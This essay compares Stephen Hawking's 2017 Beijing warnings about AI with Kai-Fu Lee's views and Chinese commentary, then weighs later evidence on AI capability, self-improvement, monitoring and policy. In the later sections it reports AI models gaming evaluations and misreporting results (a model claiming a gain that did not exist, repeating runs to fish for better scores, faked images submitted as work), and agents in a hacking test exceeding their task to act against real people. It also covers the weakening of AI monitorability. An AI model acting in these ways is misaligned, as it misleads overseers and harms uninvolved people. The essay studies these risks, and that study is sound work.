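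Accounts of Lee's reply to Hawking differ. In his published speech, Lee said the matter was unknown. CGTN reported him as saying that AI may one day destroy humans but that this is still far away. The SCMP reported him as saying that today's science does not support the conclusion, and ZDNet gave a looser version of the same remark. ZDNet also repeated the SCMP's misquotation that humans "could be superseded by AI", so it probably relied on that article rather than on independent reporting. CGTN and the SCMP both reported Lee's concern about companies misusing powerful AI, which appears in neither his published speech nor the panel transcript. He may have said it to reporters, in which case some of the differences between the accounts could come from Lee himself.

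### What changed in translation

Readers who relied on the Chinese text met a somewhat different Hawking, though anyone who knew English could check it against the original.

| Hawking's English | Chinese version | What the Chinese means |
|---|---|---|
| "conceivably destroyed by it" | 很可能被它毁灭 | very likely destroyed by it |
| "ignored by it and side-lined" | 被藐视并被边缘化 | despised by it and pushed to the margins |
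| AI "would take off on its own" | 一旦脱离束缚 | once it breaks free of its restraints |
| focus "not only" on capability | 从提升人工智能能力转移到…… | shift away from improving AI's capability to... |
| "dystopic outcomes", misprinted as "days topic outcomes" | 如今这样的话题是否会成为现实 | will topics like this now become reality? |
| "the security services would object" | 安全服务会反对 | security services, in the sense of a service that provides security, would object |

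The first change matters most. Hawking said nobody could know which of three outcomes would follow, but the translator called one of them "very likely" (很可能) in the same sentence. This was probably carelessness, since the translator also used 很可能 for "potentially" in the passage on nuclear winter and softened the English in at least one place. Hawking said superhuman AI "will" have an adverse effect if people deploy it incautiously, and the Chinese says it "may". Still, the errors about destruction, restraints and research all make Hawking sound more hostile to AI than he was.

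Coverage of Lee's June article had the reverse problem. Huanqiu (2017), a Chinese news site, reported him as saying that if machines ever became self-aware or controlled people, it would be hundreds of years from now. The report left out his "may" and so presented a guess as a forecast.

### Researchers and critics in China

By July, Zhu Yehua was presenting the debate as one between two extremes in *Science & Technology Review* (科技导报), a Chinese science journal. Zhu wrote that Hawking and Musk had always stood "firmly" on the side opposed to AI's development. That is wrong about Hawking, who in Beijing called the potential benefits "huge" and asked for research on how to obtain them safely. Even his suggestion that "perhaps we should all stop for a moment" was about where research should go next. Zhu's evidence was a 2016 article in which Hawking predicted that AI would spread unemployment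 to the middle class, but that prediction doesn't imply that he wanted to stop AI.

The Chinese researchers Zhu quotes were calmer than Hawking, and than Lee, who thought half of jobs might disappear. Deng Zhidong of Tsinghua University said in 2016 that AlphaGo's success depended on data from tens of millions of games, and that AI with general human-level ability was still very far off. Wang Feiyue of the Chinese Academy of Sciences called AI a new kind of tool. He said that workers in places that had really adopted it had changed roles rather than lost their jobs, because people still had to monitor the machines. His colleague Yi Jianqiang also expected work to change form.

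Song-Chun Zhu, then a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, was less polite. In a long essay for 视觉求索 that autumn, he complained that a physicist who had studied black holes in the 1970s, and had never studied AI, kept being brought out to predict the end of humanity. He didn't name Hawking, but the reference was clear. He compared news about AI to a children's whispering game, in which each retelling distorts the message further until it frightens the people who started it. Coverage of the Beijing address partly supports this comparison.

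Zhu's technical objection was that the AI of the day resembled a parrot, which repeats phrases without understanding them. He wanted researchers to study crows. He described one in Japan that had learned to drop nuts on a road for cars to crack, and then to use a pedestrian crossing, where it could collect its food once the lights stopped the traffic. It learned this without a teacher or a large set of examples, and its brain ran on 0.1 to 0.2 watts. Zhu took this as proof that a solution existed and that current methods had not found it. The crow is a good reason to doubt that superintelligence was close in 2017, but it also supports the first step of Hawking's argument, since it shows that ordinary matter can produce flexible intelligence using very little energy.

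On 8 July, speakers at a public discussion in Shanghai debated the question that nobody had put to Hawking in April. None of them mentioned him in the exchange printed by the newspaper Wen Hui Bao (2017). Jiang Xiaoyuan, a historian of science, said that mass unemployment would make society unstable and might end with AI destroying humanity. He compared developing AI to raising a tiger while telling oneself that it is still too small to eat anyone, and asked why people didn't settle the danger first. The computer scientist Wei Hui admitted that as long as risks were small or controllable, researchers thought more about whether something could be done. He suggested a legal limit, like those on cloning, to stop researchers from giving machines consciousness.

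Lin Longnian, a neuroscientist, thought conscious robots would be a major area of research and that countries would invest heavily in them. He warned that if China held back, American and British scientists would carry on, and China would again be weak and at the mercy of others. When asked, in effect, whether people or machines would win, he gave each a 50 percent chance. Jiang objected that with those odds there was no reason to build such robots, but he accepted Lin's point about international competition. Like Hawking, who had compared AI's dangers with those of nuclear weapons, Jiang compared military AI to the atomic bomb. He concluded that China had no choice but to develop it.

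## Where Hawking and Kai-Fu Lee disagreed, and what has happened since

Hawking and Lee agreed on more than the press coverage suggested. Hawking hoped AI would end disease and poverty, and Lee told his Hong Kong audience in 2017 that it might create enough economic value to "eradicate poverty", according to HKU. Both expected AI to destroy jobs on a large scale and thought the people building it had a duty to keep it safe.

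Hawking and Lee disagreed about how soon machines would match people, how hard such machines would be to control, and whether to first restrain the machines or the companies that own them.

### How near is AI that improves itself?

In June 2017 Lee wrote that AI might not surpass people for hundreds of years, if ever. Hawking gave no date, but he wanted researchers to prepare for an AI that redesigned itself.

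The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a fairly direct test of how much human work AI can do. It contains 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis, each with the brief, the input files and a professional's finished work. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent receives the same brief and files, and human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the professional's.

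In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1 percent, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) ("The big ranking of AI at work"). In November Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for an upgraded model, Fable 5.2, in results released with *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

These scores are not strictly comparable. In the July round, a second agent played a demanding client and sent back poor work. Fable 5 could also spend up to $150 on a project, while the other models had $50. But Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had the same kind of help from a second agent and scored only 8.3 and 6.3 percent, so the new set-up can't explain most of the rise.

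The index also leaves out physical work, work that involves dealing with people, and work whose results take time to appear. A score of 41.3 percent therefore doesn't mean that AI can do 41.3 percent of jobs. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six leading models on tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI do themselves, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models averaged 65 percent on an October version of the test.

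Even so, a sixteenfold rise in thirteen months makes "hundreds of years" very hard to defend. The new models also do work that few people can do. During testing, Fable 5.2 and its twin Mythos 5.2 solved two open problems in the physics of black holes, Hawking's field. Lee could still reply that his definition of general AI required feelings, which no freelance project tests, but that would make his forecast irrelevant to the danger Hawking described.

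Models can improve very quickly while people redesign them, so rapid progress does not by itself show that AI is redesigning itself. For Hawking's forecast to come true, AI would have to take over the redesigning and do it at an ever-increasing pace.

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether AI could do AI research alone. They chose a recent paper in which human researchers had invented a training method, and picked two models that had not seen it. They gave each model 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access, and instructed it to invent a method that would beat a strong existing one. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, adjusted for how much its method slowed training, and apparently did so by copying older techniques. Fable 5's method did not improve performance, although the model reported that it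 had.

Newer models that had probably seen the paper did better but still fell short, so coming up with the idea was not the only difficulty. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a different test with a similar result. In two cases, agents worked on the central question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's authors graded their work. The agents completed all the engineering, but the authors rejected both results.

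These experiments show that AI could not yet replace researchers in mid-2026, but they don't measure how much it was helping them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying that question at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal performance data, staff surveys and interviews. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the main estimates, which are that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice the earlier pace and that AI assistance probably accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. The pace estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the analysis, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models.

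A doubling may sound modest, but Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that it requires a much larger increase in the work researchers get done. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. The argument has two steps:

1. Models improve because companies use more computing power and because researchers find better methods. Suppose each contributes 1 unit of progress a year, for a total of 2. To reach 4 units without faster growth in computing power, better methods must contribute 3, so that part of the work has to go three times as fast. Cotra allows for anything from two to three times.
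2. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to √(labour × computing power). Going two to three times as fast with the same computing power therefore takes four to nine times the labour.

Easy discoveries also run out sooner when research goes faster, so Cotra settles on roughly ten times. Anthropic staff informally reported about twelve.

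If better models keep raising that number, progress could compound. Cotra says a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year, and Mowshowitz (2026) takes a similar view in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement). But the labour required would also rise steeply. By the same arithmetic, going from twice the old pace to four times would require better methods to contribute 7 units instead of 3, which would take 49 times the original labour. A company can't hire that many researchers, though it might run that many AI systems.

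Lee was badly wrong about the timescale, and the process Hawking described has begun only in part. AI is speeding up its own development, but people are still in charge of the research. The matter would be close to settled if models matched new human discoveries without having seen them and if another METR assessment showed that the pace had risen well beyond double. Epoch AI has divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated how far current systems automate each one, on a scale from 0 to 5. Full self-redesign would require high ratings on nearly all of them, including choosing what to study.

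### Can existing methods keep it under control?

Hawking said reinforcement learning and simple utility functions were inadequate for controlling a superintelligence. Lee was more relaxed, and in a talk in Hong Kong he called AI "just a tool for human use for the foreseeable future".

Reinforcement learning has since become central to how companies train their models. After training a model to predict text, a developer rewards it when, for example, it writes a program that passes tests or gives an answer that people rate highly. METR's list of the data it saw at Anthropic, which Mowshowitz quotes, includes reinforcement learning alongside the initial training on text.

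Hawking was talking about control, and most of this success is in capability, so it doesn't refute him. Reinforcement learning can make a system very good at earning rewards without making it pursue its designers' goals. But developers also use it to teach models to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests, and it works well enough for ordinary use. Hawking didn't suggest in his sentence that it would be so useful for shaping behaviour.

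The remaining failures look much like the ones Russell, Dewey and Tegmark predicted in 2015, though they are more sophisticated than the robot vacuum cleaner example. In the Epoch experiment, both models struggled to make progress and then repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would make a useless method look better. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of a model in training). Owen and Bye think this was probably reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the job the score was meant to measure), but they don't rule out confusion. On the Remote Labor Index, GPT-5.5 submitted faked images of a three-dimensional model, and an evaluator had to open the model itself to notice.

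If training can't guarantee good behaviour, developers need to catch bad behaviour as it happens. They commonly use one AI model to monitor another's actions and the reasoning it writes while planning them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening. In the accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that "alignment is not solved" and that some of these properties are weakening faster than they had expected. AISI had predicted the general trend in May in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a study based partly on 25 interviews with experts.

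Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) suggests that models may be getting safer while also getting harder to monitor. When monitoring is weak, it is harder to know how rare misbehaviour is.

UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes an incident in one of AISI's own hacking tests, in which AI agents went well beyond their task and used their internet access to act against real people. It was one of several such incidents across the industry that year. AISI paused its riskiest tests, limited internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran.

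The people in charge could stop the agents and did, so this was not a loss of control in the sense Hawking feared. But Lee's description of AI as a tool now needs qualifying, because the agents took sustained action that their users never asked for.

Hawking's claim about superintelligence remains untested because nobody has built one. The best available evidence would come from models whose makers deliberately give them hidden goals. If monitors and investigators who didn't know the goals kept finding them as models grew more capable, that would count against Hawking's claim. If they found fewer with each generation, that would support it, even before a superintelligence existed.

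### Should companies or machines come first?

Lee thought companies were harder to restrain than machines, and in June 2017 he wanted to tax those who gained most from AI to support people who lost their jobs. Hawking proposed treaties and open letters to deal with dangerous AI. When Lee pressed him about companies, Hawking suggested banning the use of personal information.

Both men expected AI to disrupt jobs more than it has so far. Lee predicted in 2017 that AI would displace half of all jobs within about ten years, and Fortune reported in May 2024 that he stood by this. But US unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, according to HRD America. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month, according to Fortune's "Goldman crunches the layoff math" (December 2026). The count depends on what companies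 choose to say, and it misses jobs that they never advertised because AI could do the work.

Freelancers may feel the effects earlier, since a client can stop hiring them without laying anyone off. Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, followed 49,610 freelancers on Upwork from January 2021 to March 2026. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) reports that demand fell by about 7 percent in the kinds of work most exposed to AI. Education, job history and client ratings also became worse predictors of who got hired, while price became a better one. Lee had worried about job losses, but many of these freelancers kept working even as their experience lost some of its value.

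OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, is more optimistic and finds larger budgets and more hours in AI-related projects. But both companies profit from such projects, and growth in them does not rule out losses elsewhere.

China has done a good deal about the privacy problem that Lee raised. Its Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, requires companies to have a legal basis, such as consent, for using personal data. Fines can reach 5 percent of a company's annual turnover. The law also makes the largest platforms set up supervisory bodies made up mainly of outsiders. It doesn't give small companies the data they lack, and it is much narrower than the ban Hawking suggested, because companies may still use personal data on lawful grounds and anonymised data isn't covered.

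Progress on treaties has been slower. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons, one of Hawking's short-term worries. Experts have two years to write a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding, according to The Science Diplomat's "U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty".

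Presidents Trump and Xi also discussed AI in Shenzhen that month. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", and according to the Chinese account, AI should stay "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in "The AI arms race has a new front" (December 2026). According to Voice of America, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this. Hawking would probably have welcomed these statements, but they contain nothing that inspectors could check.

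Choosing between restraining companies and restraining machines has also become harder since 2017, because companies hold most of the evidence about the machines. Anthropic gave METR unusual access, then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help competitors. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The company told investors that it might soon reach this threshold, while Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold. To prevent the self-redesign Hawking described, a government would first have to make companies disclose what they know, which raises Lee's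 question again.

Part of this disagreement is about which harms matter most, and no measurement will settle that, but evidence can help decide which to address first. Lee's priorities would look right if unemployment rose sharply while monitors still caught misbehaving systems, and Hawking's would look right if monitoring failed while jobs held up.

### What the Chinese speakers said later

Zhang Yaqin's position has changed the most. In 2017 he expected digital and biological intelligence to merge, and said nothing on the panel about extinction. He later left Baidu for Tsinghua University, and in May 2023 he signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority. In 2024 he co-wrote "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", an article in *Science* that warned of an irreversible loss of control. In October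 2025 he signed the Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The rapid progress of language models is a more likely reason for the change than Hawking's address, which he heard in 2017.

In 2017 Zhang Hongjiang treated AI's ability to surpass people as a business opportunity. He later became the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, and in March 2024 he and Zhang Yaqin signed a statement by Chinese and Western scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing. One of its "red lines" was that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. This rule would allow the kind of AI-assisted research METR studied at Anthropic, but not a system that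 kept improving itself without people.

Lee founded the company 01.AI in 2023 to build language models, and he is not among the prominent signatories of the 2023 or 2025 statements. He has come closer to Hawking on weapons. In "The Third Revolution in Warfare", a 2021 essay for *The Atlantic*, he warned that autonomous weapons could threaten human survival and discussed three remedies: requiring a person to make every decision to kill, banning the weapons, and regulating them. In support of a ban, he cited an open letter from AI researchers and other public figures, and named Hawking as a signatory.
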